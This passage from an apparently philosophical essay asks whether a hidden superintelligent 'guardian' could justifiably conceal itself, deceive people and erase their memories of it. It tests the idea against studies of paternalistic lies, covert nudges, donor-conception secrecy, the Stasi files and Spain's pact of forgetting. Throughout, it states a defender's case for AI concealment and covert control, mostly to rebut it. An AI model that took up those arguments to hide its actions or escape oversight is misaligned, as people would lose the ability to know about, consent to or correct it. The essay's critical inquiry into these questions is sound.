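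One difference is that the sister's gene is a fact about her own body, while the guardian's existence is a fact about another being and its power over the person it guards. The defender could answer that facts about others can also be facts about oneself. An adolescent who learns that the man who raised them is not their biological father learns something about what other people did, but it may also change how they see themselves. Similarly, a musician who discovered that an AI had arranged her big break might feel that her success was no longer her own.

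This answer is partly right. Laurie's idea of privacy could plausibly cover news about what a guardian had done in a particular person's life, and the musician might reasonably prefer not to hear about her big break. But it does not follow that the guardian may hide its existence. Many Germans would not want to know whether a friend had informed on them to the Stasi. That is a reason not to send them their files unasked, but it would not have been a reason for the Stasi to hide its own existence.

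It also matters whether those who keep quiet are hiding their own conduct. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a swab inside a patient, removes it during a later operation and never mentions it. The news would concern the patient's own body, it would upset her, and there would be nothing left to treat. But few people would accept that the surgeon kept quiet out of respect for her privacy. She would need to know about the swab in order to complain or find another surgeon. A hidden guardian would likewise be concealing its own actions, unlike the doctor who says nothing to Peter's sister. Tegmark's AI also watches everything people do, so it would be invading their privacy on an enormous scale while citing their privacy as a reason not to tell them.

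The factors that Laurie asks doctors to weigh do not clearly favour the guardian either. No doctor can make an untreatable dementia treatable, but people would be powerless over a guardian only if it did not respond to them, as Anna's guardian does not in the regret model. Laurie also leaves the weighing to professionals who answer to colleagues, regulators and courts. A hidden guardian would weigh other people's interest in knowing against its own interest in secrecy, and nobody could review its decision.

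Finally, Laurie is concerned with disclosures that people have not sought. A patient who asks for a result should normally get it, and Article 10(2) of the Oviedo Convention states this entitlement before the exception for people who would rather not know. His account could therefore justify a guardian in not volunteering details of what it had done in someone's life, but not in deceiving people who asked or erasing evidence they might find.

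Davies and Savulescu also consider whether an absolute right to refuse information might be justified because it protects patients from domination by doctors. In political philosophy, domination means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person never uses it. Davies and Savulescu reject this argument as too cautious, because it would stop doctors from doing even quite basic parts of their job. If it did succeed, though, it would count against a hidden guardian. The right would be meant to give people control over those who hold information about them, and a hidden guardian would hold more information than any doctor and be subject to no control at all.

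A defender could also appeal to the general good instead of anyone's right not to know. Mirshekari and Zargari describe and reject the view that letting people avoid bad genetic news reduces anxiety and keeps society stable. Their main reply is that people who do not know their risks miss the chance of early treatment. This reply would fail against a guardian that quietly prevented the diseases. But the defender would then be arguing that someone else may decide what people know because society is happier that way, and this would apply equally to people who want to be told.

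The defender can also appeal to Mill's bridge. Mill thought it permissible to seize a traveller who does not know that the bridge is dangerous. Davies and Savulescu read this as an appeal to hypothetical consent, in which we can safely assume that the traveller would rather be grabbed than fall into the river. A hidden guardian might do better by mending the bridge overnight, so that the traveller crosses without being seized or frightened. But Mill allows the interference only until the traveller knows about the danger, after which he may cross if he likes. To justify secretly mending the bridge, and doing the same for the rest of the traveller's life, we would have to be equally sure that he cares more about an undisturbed journey than about knowing who controls the bridges.

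## What people think of being kept unaware by others

Studies of deliberate ignorance exclude facts that somebody else conceals, so they can't show how people feel about being kept unaware. Research on lying, hidden influence and family secrets is more relevant because it covers cases where one party decides what another will know. Some of it supports the case for a hidden guardian better than any survey about death or divorce does.

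### Lies that people approve of

The psychologist Emma Levine found in *Community standards of deception* (2022) that people accept deception, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. According to *Eight ways lying seen as moral*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where she works, the harm is unnecessary if the truth would cause pain without helping the person learn or having much long-term value.

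In one of her studies, participants read about a manager with a list of employees who will lose their jobs within a month. One of them drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask for news. Just under 23% of participants thought it would be acceptable for the manager to lie. When the story added that the employee was getting married the next day, 52% thought so.

Levine identified eight situations in which most people thought lying was ethical. They accepted lying to someone who was emotionally fragile, close to death or likely to be confused by the truth. They also accepted lies that helped a person save face in public or concentrate on something important, and lies about matters that were trivial, subjective or outside the person's control.

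Levine notes that liars often approve of lies that the people they deceive do not. But when a lie clearly prevented unnecessary harm, most participants approved, whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the person deceived or an onlooker. A defender of the hidden guardian could therefore argue that keeping people unaware of it passes Levine's test if the news would distress them, teach them nothing and leave them powerless. These participants also approved of concealment by someone else, which the German surveys never asked about.

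The deceptions they had in mind were much smaller than a hidden guardian's, though. A guardian would permanently conceal the central fact. One participant would rather have heard that a dog killed by a negligent driver had died peacefully in its sleep, but would still have known that the dog was dead. The employee would find out about the job soon after the honeymoon.

The condition about control also limits what people would accept. Another participant wanted friends to be honest about a bad outfit at home, where there was time to change, but to lie about it once they were all at the bar. By that reasoning, people would want to be told about a guardian if they could still influence what it did.

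Approving of one lie is also different from approving of a practice of lying. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) starts from the puzzle that people justify particular lies that seem to prevent harm, yet endorse honesty as a policy for all times and circumstances. A hidden guardian would need people to endorse the opposite policy, since its concealment would cover everyone and never end.

### Lies that people resent

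In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) studied lies that are meant to help someone but require the liar to guess what is best for that person. Across seven experiments with 2,260 participants, people consistently disliked these lies and those who told them.

Five of the experiments used a coin-flip game. Participants believed they had a partner, though a computer played that part. In the first version, it worked like this:

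1. The partner sees how a coin landed and reports heads or tails, truthfully or not.
2. The participant calls heads or tails. A correct call leads to one prize and a wrong call to another, but only the partner knows what the prizes are.
3. The participant then learns how the coin really landed and what both prizes were.

In one condition, the two prizes were different gambles, a 50% chance of $1 or a 25% chance of $2.25, which people in a pilot study had liked about equally. A partner who lied to steer someone towards one of them was guessing which one that person would prefer. In the other condition, the person got two tickets for a gamble if the partner lied and only one if the partner told the truth, so the lie was clearly helpful. Participants then rated the partner's moral character from 1 to 7.

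| Effect of the lie | Rating of an honest partner | Rating of a lying partner |
|---|---|---|
| A different gamble, about equally attractive | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A second ticket for the same gamble | 3.99 | 4.54 |

The lower row may overstate how much people reward helpful lies. The difference was borderline significant, and in a larger experiment with 534 people, the helpful liar did not score reliably higher than the honest partner. The penalty for guessing was large in both experiments.

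People rated the liar lower partly because they doubted the liar's good intentions, felt the lie violated their autonomy and thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. The lie itself partly caused that last belief. The researchers varied which prize went with the lie, but participants who heard a lie still tended to think they had received the wrong prize.

A further experiment tested this by first asking 223 people whether they would prefer $10 at once or $30 in three months. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who later got a chance at the prize they preferred were more satisfied than those who didn't (5.70 compared with 4.33). Those who heard the truth were more satisfied than those who heard a lie (5.49 compared with 4.65), and the lie reduced satisfaction by about the same amount whether or not the prize was the one they preferred. But getting a chance at the preferred prize affected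 satisfaction more than hearing the truth did. A defender of the guardian could reasonably conclude that people who resented its secrecy might still prefer a good outcome with a lie to a bad one without it.

In one experiment, explaining a lie improved participants' opinion of the liar's character but did not reduce the penalty they imposed. Some partners added the message "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Participants could then take away up to $10 of the partner's possible bonus. They took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest partners, and the message made no difference to either amount.

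The last experiment included a story much closer to the case of the hidden guardian. A local official tells a community meeting that there is no security threat, and weeks later it emerges that the official knew of substantial evidence for one. Some participants also read that the official sincerely believed that the public could do nothing about the threat and would be happier not worrying. They rated the official's character at 3.65, which was higher than the 3.27 given by those who read nothing about motives but still below the midpoint of 4.

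This seems to conflict with Levine's finding that people accept lies about things they can't control. But participants may not have shared the official's belief that the public was powerless, since people can leave a town or keep their children at home. Participants also didn't rate an honest official for comparison.

The two sets of findings are consistent if people forgive a lie when they can see that it was in their interest, but resent it when someone else decided that for them. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, gives the example of a doctor who gives a couple false hope that one of them, who has terminal cancer, may soon be eligible for a new treatment. The doctor knows that the couple want the lie if they have said they would rather stay hopeful than hear everything, but is guessing if they have never discussed it. In an experiment using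 similar stories, 388 people rated the character of liars who knew the other person's wishes at 4.54, compared with 3.99 for liars who did not.

A superintelligence might be able to work out what each person wants without asking, so it would guess much less than the doctor. But it would also know who wanted to be told, and if it kept the secret from them, it would knowingly override their wishes.

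These experiments concern false statements, whereas a guardian might mostly keep silent, which Lupoli and colleagues leave for future research. People may judge silence more mildly than an outright lie. But a guardian that arranged false explanations for its actions, for example by giving a dictator a stroke that looked natural, would be doing more than keeping silent.

### Open and covert nudges

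The protector god also influences what people do without their noticing. The closest thing researchers have studied is the nudge, a small change in how options are presented that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, compared attitudes to open and covert nudges. They asked 2,775 people in the United States and Canada to imagine choosing between two employers, or in one case two credit card companies. Only one of the two had a programme to improve its employees' or customers' decisions.

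Each person read about only one version. In one pair, the employer's cafeteria either displayed the nutritional content of all its food or put the sweets and crisps where they were harder to reach. The open version made people view the employer or company more favourably in four of the five settings (eating, shopping, exercise and investing), but made no difference in the fifth, productivity at work.

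However, half of the people who read a covert version thought that it worked mainly on conscious decisions. The result for four settings excludes everyone who made this mistake or the opposite one. With everyone included, the preference for openness was clear in only three settings, and the cafeteria was not among them. People apparently mind a nudge only if it seems covert to them, so they may not mind a guardian they don't notice.

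Other surveys also find a preference for openness. *Better off as judged by themselves*, a study of nudges aimed at the respondents' own habits, reports that earlier research consistently found that people rate such measures more favourably when they know how the measures work. But someone who prefers an open nudge may still accept a covert one. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that solid majorities of Europeans and Americans support nudges in general.

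Experiments suggest that nudges still work when people are told about them, which makes covert influence harder to defend. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", and many experiments have since tested this by telling some participants about the nudge and not others. Bruns and colleagues combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosure, on average, strengthened the effect on what people chose. When they kept only the few studies that also included people who had received no nudge, disclosure made no significant difference.

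This evidence is narrow. Of the 117 results, 88% concerned defaults, where people get an option unless they choose another, and nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory. Many participants also don't take in the disclosure, according to Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024). In several studies, only about half or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about it. The choices of people who missed the disclosure can't show how they would respond if they knew. Disclosure does sometimes change what people choose. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, disclosing the default cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

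Tegmark's AI hides to preserve people's feeling of freedom rather than to be more effective, and some of the nudge experiments measured a similar feeling. Michaelsen reports studies in which people who knew about a default felt as autonomous, and as satisfied with their choice, as people who did not know. A default in an online questionnaire is a trivial intrusion compared with a guardian who watches over everything, but these findings do not support the assumption that people must be unaware of an influence to feel free.

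The timing of the disclosure also seems to matter. In the studies Michaelsen reviews, telling people about a nudge beforehand did not worsen their opinion of its designer. In two experiments where people learned about the nudge only afterwards, their opinion did get worse. These were separate comparisons, so they don't prove that the delay was the cause.

A nudge can also work on people who don't want it, while lowering welfare (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024, *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*). So even if a guardian improved people's behaviour, that would not show that they were better off or that they had agreed to it.

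### Deciding for someone who doesn't know

People might be more willing to accept a guardian if they thought ignorant people need someone to decide for them. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested whether people take control away from others who know less. In each experiment, one person could choose between a sure sum of money and a lottery. A second person, the decider, could leave that choice alone or impose one of the options. The decider knew the lottery's odds and had no money at stake.

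In the first experiment, 300 students in Cologne made this decision for choosers with different amounts of information. Some choosers would see no sample draws from the lottery before choosing, others would see up to 1,000, and others would learn the exact odds. Deciders intervened less often when the chooser would know more. In the second experiment, with 600 students, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the odds and about 8% when the chooser knew them exactly.

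Ignorance therefore made interference more acceptable, which lends some support to the case for a guardian. But even when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, 78% of the deciders left the choice alone. When they could decide whether the chooser would learn the odds, most chose to provide the information.

The minority who withheld information were more likely to intervene. Grossmann's explanation is that a decider who wants a particular outcome can "launder her intervention by keeping the Chooser uninformed", because interfering with an ignorant person looks more justified. Only about 3.3% of the deciders seemed to do this. A hidden guardian that cited people's ignorance to justify acting for them would be doing the same on a much larger scale, since it would have caused that ignorance.

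Deciders who intervened did not always choose what the other person wanted, even when they knew it. When both preferred the sure sum, the decider imposed it in 79.6% of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, the decider imposed it in only 52.2%. Some people who like to take risks themselves apparently hesitate to take them for someone else. A guardian designed by such people might be more cautious than the public it protected would like, and if it were hidden, nobody could ask for it to be less cautious.

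The people in control were students deciding about small sums for strangers. The experiments recorded what they did, but not how the strangers felt about having an option imposed on them or information kept from them.

### People conceived with a donor's sperm or eggs

Not being told that one was donor-conceived is much closer to having a hidden guardian than declining a test result is. When parents conceive with a stranger's sperm or eggs and don't tell the child, they conceal a basic fact about the child's life, often for decades and often with good intentions. The child usually has no reason to suspect there is anything to ask about.

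Donor conception can stay secret into adulthood. *Perspectives on sperm donor anonymity*, a 2024 study of donor-conceived adults in Belgium, reports that 55.7% learned how they were conceived late, defined as at age 12 or older, and that this group found out at 26 on average. The average age of discovery was about 24 for people raised by heterosexual couples and about 4 for people raised by lesbian couples, who could hardly hide that someone else was involved.

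Parents did not always control how their children learned the truth. Of the Belgians who found out late, 37.7% heard it from their mother, 19.3% heard it from a third party, and 16.7% discovered it on their own. In another study of donor-conceived adults, *I have to remind myself that everyone's search is different*, 12 people had found out from a genetic test. Parents who decided on secrecy in the 1970s could not have foreseen that their children would be able to order such a test by post.

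People who learn early how they were conceived seem to take it well. *Disclosure of sperm donation* reviews earlier research and reports that young children tend to react neutrally or positively. In *The perspectives of adolescents conceived using surrogacy, egg or sperm donation*, most of the teenagers were unconcerned about how their parents had conceived them, and none was distressed.

For *The experiences of adolescents and adults conceived by sperm donation* (2009), Jadva, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 165 members of the Donor Sibling Registry, an American website that connects people conceived with the same donor. Those who found out later in life that they were donor-conceived felt more negative about their conception than those who found out earlier, and some were angry with their mothers for lying to them. People who join such a website probably care more about their origins than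 other donor-conceived people do, so the survey can't show how common this anger is.

A British study led by the psychologist Susan Golombok avoids that problem by following families from the child's infancy. *The role of age of disclosure of biological origins* (Ilioi, Blake and colleagues, 2016) covers the children at 14, comparing 87 families who had used donated sperm or eggs or a surrogate mother with 54 who had conceived naturally. Among the families who had told their child about their origins, those who did so before the child was seven had better relationships, and their children had higher wellbeing. When the children were 20, Golombok and colleagues (2023) again found that those who had known by seven had better relationships with their mothers. Early honesty may not be the whole cause, because parents who talk openly about donors may also talk openly about other things.

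The same study contains the best evidence for secrecy. As far as the researchers could measure, there was no overall difference at 14 between the families who had told their child and those who had not, and the teenagers who didn't know were doing as well as those who did. A defender of the guardian could fairly say that a well-kept secret need not harm the people it is kept from.

But the researchers could not ask these teenagers what they thought of the secret without giving it away. Interviews with donor-conceived people leave out those who don't know for the same reason, and they may be a large group. *I know it's not normal but it's normal to me*, a study of donor-conceived young adults, says this population is so hard to study because heterosexual couples often don't tell their children. Everyone who has given an opinion about being kept unaware had already learned the secret. We know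 how some of the others are doing, but not whether they would have agreed to the secrecy.

### Approval beforehand and judgement afterwards

People who consider a deception in advance seem more accepting than people who discover one. Most of Levine's participants would want someone to lie to them in some circumstances, while Lupoli's participants judged the liar less favorably and many donor-conceived adults resented their parents' deception. No study appears to have followed the same people from approving of a secret to finding out about it. The difference could therefore come from the kind of secret rather than the timing, since a white lie about an outfit matters much less than a lie about who someone's father is.

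A defender of secrecy could object that much of the distress behind the later judgements may come from how people found out. Someone who learns about their donor from a genetic test at 40 learns at the same moment that they were deceived for decades, and perhaps learns it from a company instead of a parent. If the objection is right, it gives parents a reason to tell children early, but a superintelligence might avoid the distress just by hiding better than parents can.

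This is a good reply to anyone who uses the resentment to measure the harm done by a perfectly kept secret. It is less useful for establishing consent, because an informed public would know about the concealment, as the donor-conceived adults do. The contentment of people who never found out can't replace that public's answer.

An informed public would still differ from those adults in one important way, because it could agree before anyone deceived it. It would be more like the couple who told their doctor they wanted to stay hopeful. The experiments suggest that knowing someone's wishes in advance makes a lie considerably more acceptable, so a guardian that people had asked to hide would be much easier to justify than one that had assumed they would want it to.

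Their children would not have asked, however. If a generation agreed to a hidden guardian and then let it erase the memory, its descendants would be like donor-conceived children living with a secret that their parents had chosen for them. Unlike the parents of donor-conceived children, though, these parents could not change their minds and tell them, because they would have forgotten the guardian themselves.

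## When a whole society decides whether to know

A society can decide what to know about its own past, much as parents decide what a child will know about a donor, but it does so in public. East Germans faced this decision in 1990 over the files of the Stasi, the secret police that had spied on them. Germany opened the files and let each person decide whether to look. In Spain, the main parties agreed in 1977, two years after the dictator Francisco Franco died, to leave the past alone. Spain's decision is the closer parallel to a public that agrees to a hidden guardian.

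### The argument over the Stasi files

Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, report that by 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 200,000 unofficial informants. It bugged homes, tapped telephones and followed people on a massive scale. East Germans knew it existed, but they usually did not know whether it was watching them or who was helping it.

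As the regime collapsed in the autumn of 1989, the minister in charge of the Stasi ordered its local offices to destroy papers. Civil rights activists stormed several offices that December and the Berlin headquarters in January because they wanted the files as proof of what the state had done. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2015), the research service of the German parliament, there were too few activists to secure the files, and the destruction continued.

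In August 1990 East Germany's only freely elected parliament passed a law on the Stasi's files, with one vote against. The law did not allow people to read their own files, but it entitled them to be told what the Stasi had stored about them.

The West German interior ministry, which was negotiating reunification, wanted to place the Stasi files under the Federal Archives, whose rules would have closed them for 30 years. It also saw a data protection problem in giving anyone access to material the Stasi had collected illegally. This argument had some merit, since a file on one person also contains private details about friends and relatives. Other opponents of access feared that people would take revenge on informants. Helmut Schmidt, a former West German chancellor, thought it would have been best if the files had burned.

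When the draft unification treaty left out the East German law, activists occupied the headquarters again, from 4 to 28 September 1990 (GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history). Christine Grabe, a member of the East German parliament, the Volkskammer, joined the occupation and a hunger strike. She told the parliament that the occupiers wanted the Stasi's personal files handed to the people they described (Volkskammer, 1990). The two governments then agreed that the parliament of the reunified country would take full account of the East German law's principles.

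That parliament passed the Stasi Records Act by a large majority in November 1991, and the first people read their files on 2 January 1992. A rival bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag also guaranteed access to the files, so access was no longer the main dispute by the time of the vote. In *Alle Staatsgewalt geht von den Akten aus*, Gill (1993) notes that members of Bündnis 90, the party closest to the activists, voted against the act or abstained. He suggests that Joachim Gauck, the activist who ran the new archive, may have been the only civil rights campaigner who was happy with it.

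The act dealt with the privacy problem by limiting what each reader sees. Archivists black out details about other people, and informants appear under code names. Readers who want the real names must ask for them separately. The Federal Archives, which took over the files in 2021, received 5,000 such requests between July 2023 and June 2025 and can now identify about 64% of the code names (Bundesarchiv, 2025). People can therefore learn what the Stasi wrote about them without learning who supplied it, much as some carriers of the Huntington's mutation want to know that they have it but not its length.

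### Those who never applied

By the end of 2020, nearly 2.17 million people had applied to see their files, about 408,000 of them from West Germany. Nobody knows how many people chose not to apply, but Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate how many could have done so:

1. A representative survey covered 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 42% thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them.
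2. If the same share of all East German adults thought so, about 5.25 million people had a reason to apply.
3. That is more than twice the number of applications, so more people have stayed away than have applied.

The survey also supports this conclusion, because only 28% of those who thought they might have a file had applied to see it. In the later German survey about imagined situations, roughly six in ten respondents said they would want to know whether friends or relatives had informed on them. The two surveys covered different people and asked different questions, but the gap resembles the one between how many people say they intend to be tested for Huntington's disease and how many take the test.

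As with Huntington's disease, not everyone who stayed away chose not to know. Some may never have got round to applying, and others may have no file, since archivists find nothing in about two-fifths of cases. People also apply late. The Bundesarchiv received 39,825 first applications in the two years to June 2025, more than three decades after the files opened, and says some people apply when they retire.

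### Reasons for not reading a file

To learn why people had decided against seeing their Stasi files, Hertwig and Ellerbrock used newspapers and radio to find East Germans who believed the Stasi had kept a file on them but had not applied to see it. A market research company surveyed 134 of these volunteers at home, starting in November 2017. Their median age was 65. An interviewer also spoke with 22 others for an average of about two hours each.

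The researchers compiled the survey's 15 reasons from public figures' statements, a discussion evening at a museum in Dresden and five trial interviews. Respondents could choose as many reasons as they liked and chose about five on average.

| Reason for not reading the file | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague might have been an informant | 58.2% |
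| A friend or relative might have been an informant | 54.5% |
| It could damage their ability to trust people | 44.0% |
| The application involves too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| They already know what the file contains | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
| It could make them doubt their judgement of character | 30.6% |
| The information may be inaccurate | 29.1% |
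| It would force difficult decisions on them | 27.6% |
| They know people who regretted reading theirs | 22.4% |
| They were loyal citizens of East Germany | 21.6% |
| Most people around them have not read theirs | 14.9% |
| It would bring back memories of oppression | 14.2% |
| It would remind them of their own shameful behaviour | 8.2% |

The most common answer, that the information was irrelevant, is misleading by itself. Of the 105 people who gave it, 104 also gave other reasons, and 73 worried that somebody close to them had been an informant. One interviewee, who used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times, said that knowing who had informed on him could not change the past, but also that it could haunt him for life and destroy friendships.

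People who blamed bureaucracy could also have another reason. One man who complained about the paperwork had filled in the forms more than once without sending them. He then said that he did not want to read who had betrayed him, and that he suspected his former partner.

Many interviewees seemed never to have considered that their file might clear the person they suspected. One woman thought that her sister had informed on her and feared that proof would split the family, but the file might have shown that her sister was innocent. Hertwig and Ellerbrock see this focus on the worst outcome as support for the regret model, though they did not set out to test it.

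The participants were volunteers who wanted to talk about their decision, so the percentages cannot show how common each reason is among the millions who never applied. A third of the volunteers had belonged to the ruling party. None of the 22 interviewees reported severe persecution such as imprisonment or physical abuse. Hertwig and Ellerbrock suggest that people who suffered it may feel a stronger need to read their files.

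### Private ignorance and public knowledge

Everyone in the study knew that the Stasi had existed, roughly how it had worked and where to apply for their file, but they declined to learn what it had written about them and who had helped it. The public decision to open the archive therefore left individuals free not to read their files, and the same person could want the country to examine its past and still prefer not to know their own. One interviewee called his refusal to read his file an "act of opposition" to how reunified Germany treated the East, but he also thought the country needed a full examination of the East German past.

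A former Stasi officer who had not read his own file agreed with Schmidt that the files should have burned, because opening them had ruined informants' lives. The survey did not ask whether respondents would have preferred the archive to stay closed, so it cannot show how many agreed with him. The number of unread files is not evidence that the public wanted the archive closed, because people can decline to read their own file without wanting the archive closed to everyone else.

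A defender of the hidden guardian could point out that some interviewees thought surveillance was normal. One former teacher educator said all countries monitor their citizens. This shows some tolerance of being watched, but she was comparing one known institution with others. She also said she would think much less of any acquaintance who turned out to have informed on her.

However, a public decision to open the files can make it harder for individuals to remain ignorant. The former teacher educator and her husband had been instructed to break off contact with her daughter, who had started going out with someone from a non-socialist country. The daughter later read her own file, which probably mentioned her mother, and told her mother she had read it. The mother did not ask what was in it, and she remained ignorant only because her daughter did not tell her. Someone who wants to be certain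 of never learning what is in the files therefore has a reason to want the whole archive closed. Likewise, someone who wanted to be certain of never hearing about a guardian would have a reason to want the news kept from everyone.

Germany accepted this risk for the sake of people who wanted to know. The same arrangement for a guardian would make the AI's existence and methods public and let each person decide whether to learn what it had done in their own life.

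### Spain's pact of forgetting

Spain made a different decision about its past. Franco won the civil war of 1936 to 1939, in which hundreds of thousands of people died, and ruled until his death in 1975. His forces shot many opponents and left their bodies in unmarked graves. In October 1977, four months after the first free elections in over 40 years, parliament passed an amnesty law by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions. It covered politically motivated crimes by the regime's opponents and crimes that officials and police had committed in persecuting them. Hertwig and Ellerbrock describe it as a blanket amnesty for the perpetrators and victims of Franco's repression.

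The law was part of a wider, unwritten agreement later called the pact of forgetting. The main parties would hold no trials or official inquiries into the war and the dictatorship, and would avoid using that history against each other. Many of those who accepted this had suffered under Franco. The Communist trade unionist Marcelino Camacho, who had spent years in Franco's prisons, told parliament that the Communists had buried their dead and their resentments. Xabier Arzalluz, a Basque nationalist, called the law a forgetting by everyone for everyone.

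One argument that this silence protected democracy is that the army, the police and the courts were still full of people who had served Franco, and officers who faced trial would have had a strong reason to overthrow the new government. Armed Civil Guards seized parliament in an attempted coup in February 1981, which shows that the danger was real. The political scientist Paloma Aguilar has argued that memories of the civil war made Spaniards so determined never to repeat it that they valued peace and compromise above justice. Former supporters of the regime and Communists were able to write a constitution together, and voters approved it by a large majority in 1978.

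Ancient societies made similar choices. Hertwig and Ellerbrock cite the historian Christian Meier, who argues that people in the ancient world thought forgetting was essential after a conflict, because perpetrators, followers and victims had to live together again. These societies punished only the leaders of the defeated side.

Spain is good evidence that democracy can survive without a reckoning, but weaker evidence that Spanish democracy needed the silence. Growing wealth and the hope of joining the European Community may also have helped it survive. Portugal removed many officials of its old regime after its 1974 revolution and still became a stable democracy, though only after a turbulent period that included a failed coup. Argentina's experience supports the case for silence, since it tried its former military rulers in 1985 and faced army revolts from 1987. None of these cases shows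 what would have happened in Spain if parliament had chosen differently.

### How Spain changed its mind

The silence weakened as a new generation grew up. In 2000 the journalist Emilio Silva arranged the excavation of a roadside grave in the north-western province of León to look for his grandfather, whom Franco's supporters had shot in 1936. The grave held 13 bodies, and a DNA test identified one as his grandfather's. Other families asked for help finding their relatives, and these requests led to a national campaign.

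In 2007 parliament responded with a law that recognised the victims of the war and the dictatorship, ordered the removal of Francoist symbols from public buildings and provided for help in finding graves. It declared the sentences of Franco's political courts illegitimate but did not annul them. A second law, in 2022, annulled them and made the state responsible for searching for the missing. The main conservative party opposed both laws, partly because it thought they reopened old wounds. Neither law repealed the 1977 amnesty.

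### What the Spanish case can support

A defender of the hidden guardian can use Spain to show that a society can knowingly accept serious losses to leave a painful subject alone. Spaniards who supported the pact gave up trials, and often the chance to recover a relative's body, for the sake of a peaceful democracy. The surveys don't show this, because the Germans who said they would rather not know when they will die gave up nothing by saying so. If people would accept such losses to protect a new democracy, they might also do so to protect a feeling of freedom.

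But the pact was mainly an agreement about what to do with knowledge, and it did not make people ignorant. Historians wrote about the war throughout the transition, and some families in Navarre and La Rioja dug up mass graves in the late 1970s. The historian Santos Juliá argued that people can decide to cast something into oblivion (*echar al olvido*) only if they remember it, because they have to know what they are agreeing not to bring up. Camacho knew which resentments he was burying. A public that agreed to a guardian and then had its memory erased would know what it had agreed to only until the erasure.

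This difference also allowed Spain to change course. Silva could look for his grandfather because his family remembered the killing and the bones were still in the ground. In Germany, too, about a quarter of recent first applications to the Stasi archive concern close relatives who have died or gone missing, and the Bundesarchiv reports growing interest from younger people who want to understand their family's history. They have less access than the dead person would have had, but they can still look even if the previous generation chose not to. Tegmark's AI would prevent this by removing both the memories and the evidence.

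It is also unclear how freely Spaniards agreed. Elected members of parliament approved the amnesty, but there was no referendum on whether to keep silent about the past. The parties also negotiated while the army could still overthrow them, so some who accepted the pact may have seen it as the least bad option. In other cases silence mainly suits the guilty. Hertwig and Ellerbrock note that for decades after 1945 Germany wished to forget its responsibility for the Holocaust, and few people would treat that wish as consent by the victims. A superintelligence that proposed its own concealment would be the most powerful party to the agreement, and the silence would cover its conduct.

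A defender could reply that a guardian's secrecy need not be permanent. West German archive rules closed files for 30 years, and anyone could find out that the files existed and when they would open. A guardian could similarly hide for 30 years, then reveal itself and ask whether people wanted another 30. This would give each generation a say and be much closer to what Spain did than permanent concealment would. But Spaniards could have reopened the past in any year they chose, whereas people under this arrangement would have to wait for the AI to remind them, and would not know if it broke its promise and let the date pass.

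## Surveys about illusory worlds and a hidden superintelligence

If people let a guardian erase all their memories of it, they would be choosing to live with a false picture of their world, unlike the Spaniards who accepted the pact of forgetting. Philosophers have asked hundreds of people about a similar choice, using thought experiments in which someone can live inside an illusion and forget that it is one.

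### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, people enter for life and do not remember entering, so knowing that the experiences are artificial cannot spoil their pleasure. Friendly aliens provide the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

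Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he used this against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. His argument is also relevant to Tegmark's protector god, which stays hidden because people are happier when they feel free. If people care about more than how their lives feel, their happiness may not be enough to justify the illusion.

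*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's original story. But about a third of those 66 seemed to disregard the terms of the story, for example by doubting that the machine would work.

People also object less when the illusion is less drastic. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of participants would enter the machine but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they stay in the real world. A hidden guardian would also leave people's friends and surroundings real, though it would mislead them about why some things happen. A defender could reasonably expect more people to accept a guardian than to enter Nozick's machine.

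### People who are already in the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking people to imagine they were already in the machine. In *APA Member Interview* (Sosis, 2026), he said he had found Nozick's example unconvincing because he had met so many people who constantly tried to escape reality, for instance through drugs or video games. He suspected that people turn the machine down because their lives are fairly good, or because they don't want to give up a life they know.

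*A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes his story. Mr Smith rings your doorbell on a Saturday morning and explains that somebody has plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. Everything you have experienced came from a computer program. You can go back to your real life or stay, in which case Mr Smith's organisation will remove your memory of the conversation.

Different students read different versions. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for the first three, and Ross reports the fourth, which comes from a second experiment.

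| What the story said about the person's real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life they have experienced so far | 59% |

Only 24 students read each of the first three versions, so the difference between 46% and 50% is a single student. The prison clearly affected people's answers, but the study was too small to show whether Monaco did. De Brigard recalled in the interview that most participants wanted to stay, but that was true only of the second and fourth versions. Weijers reports that Basil Smith later tried a similar story on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay. Smith's version put more emphasis on having to start a new life outside, which may explain the higher figure.

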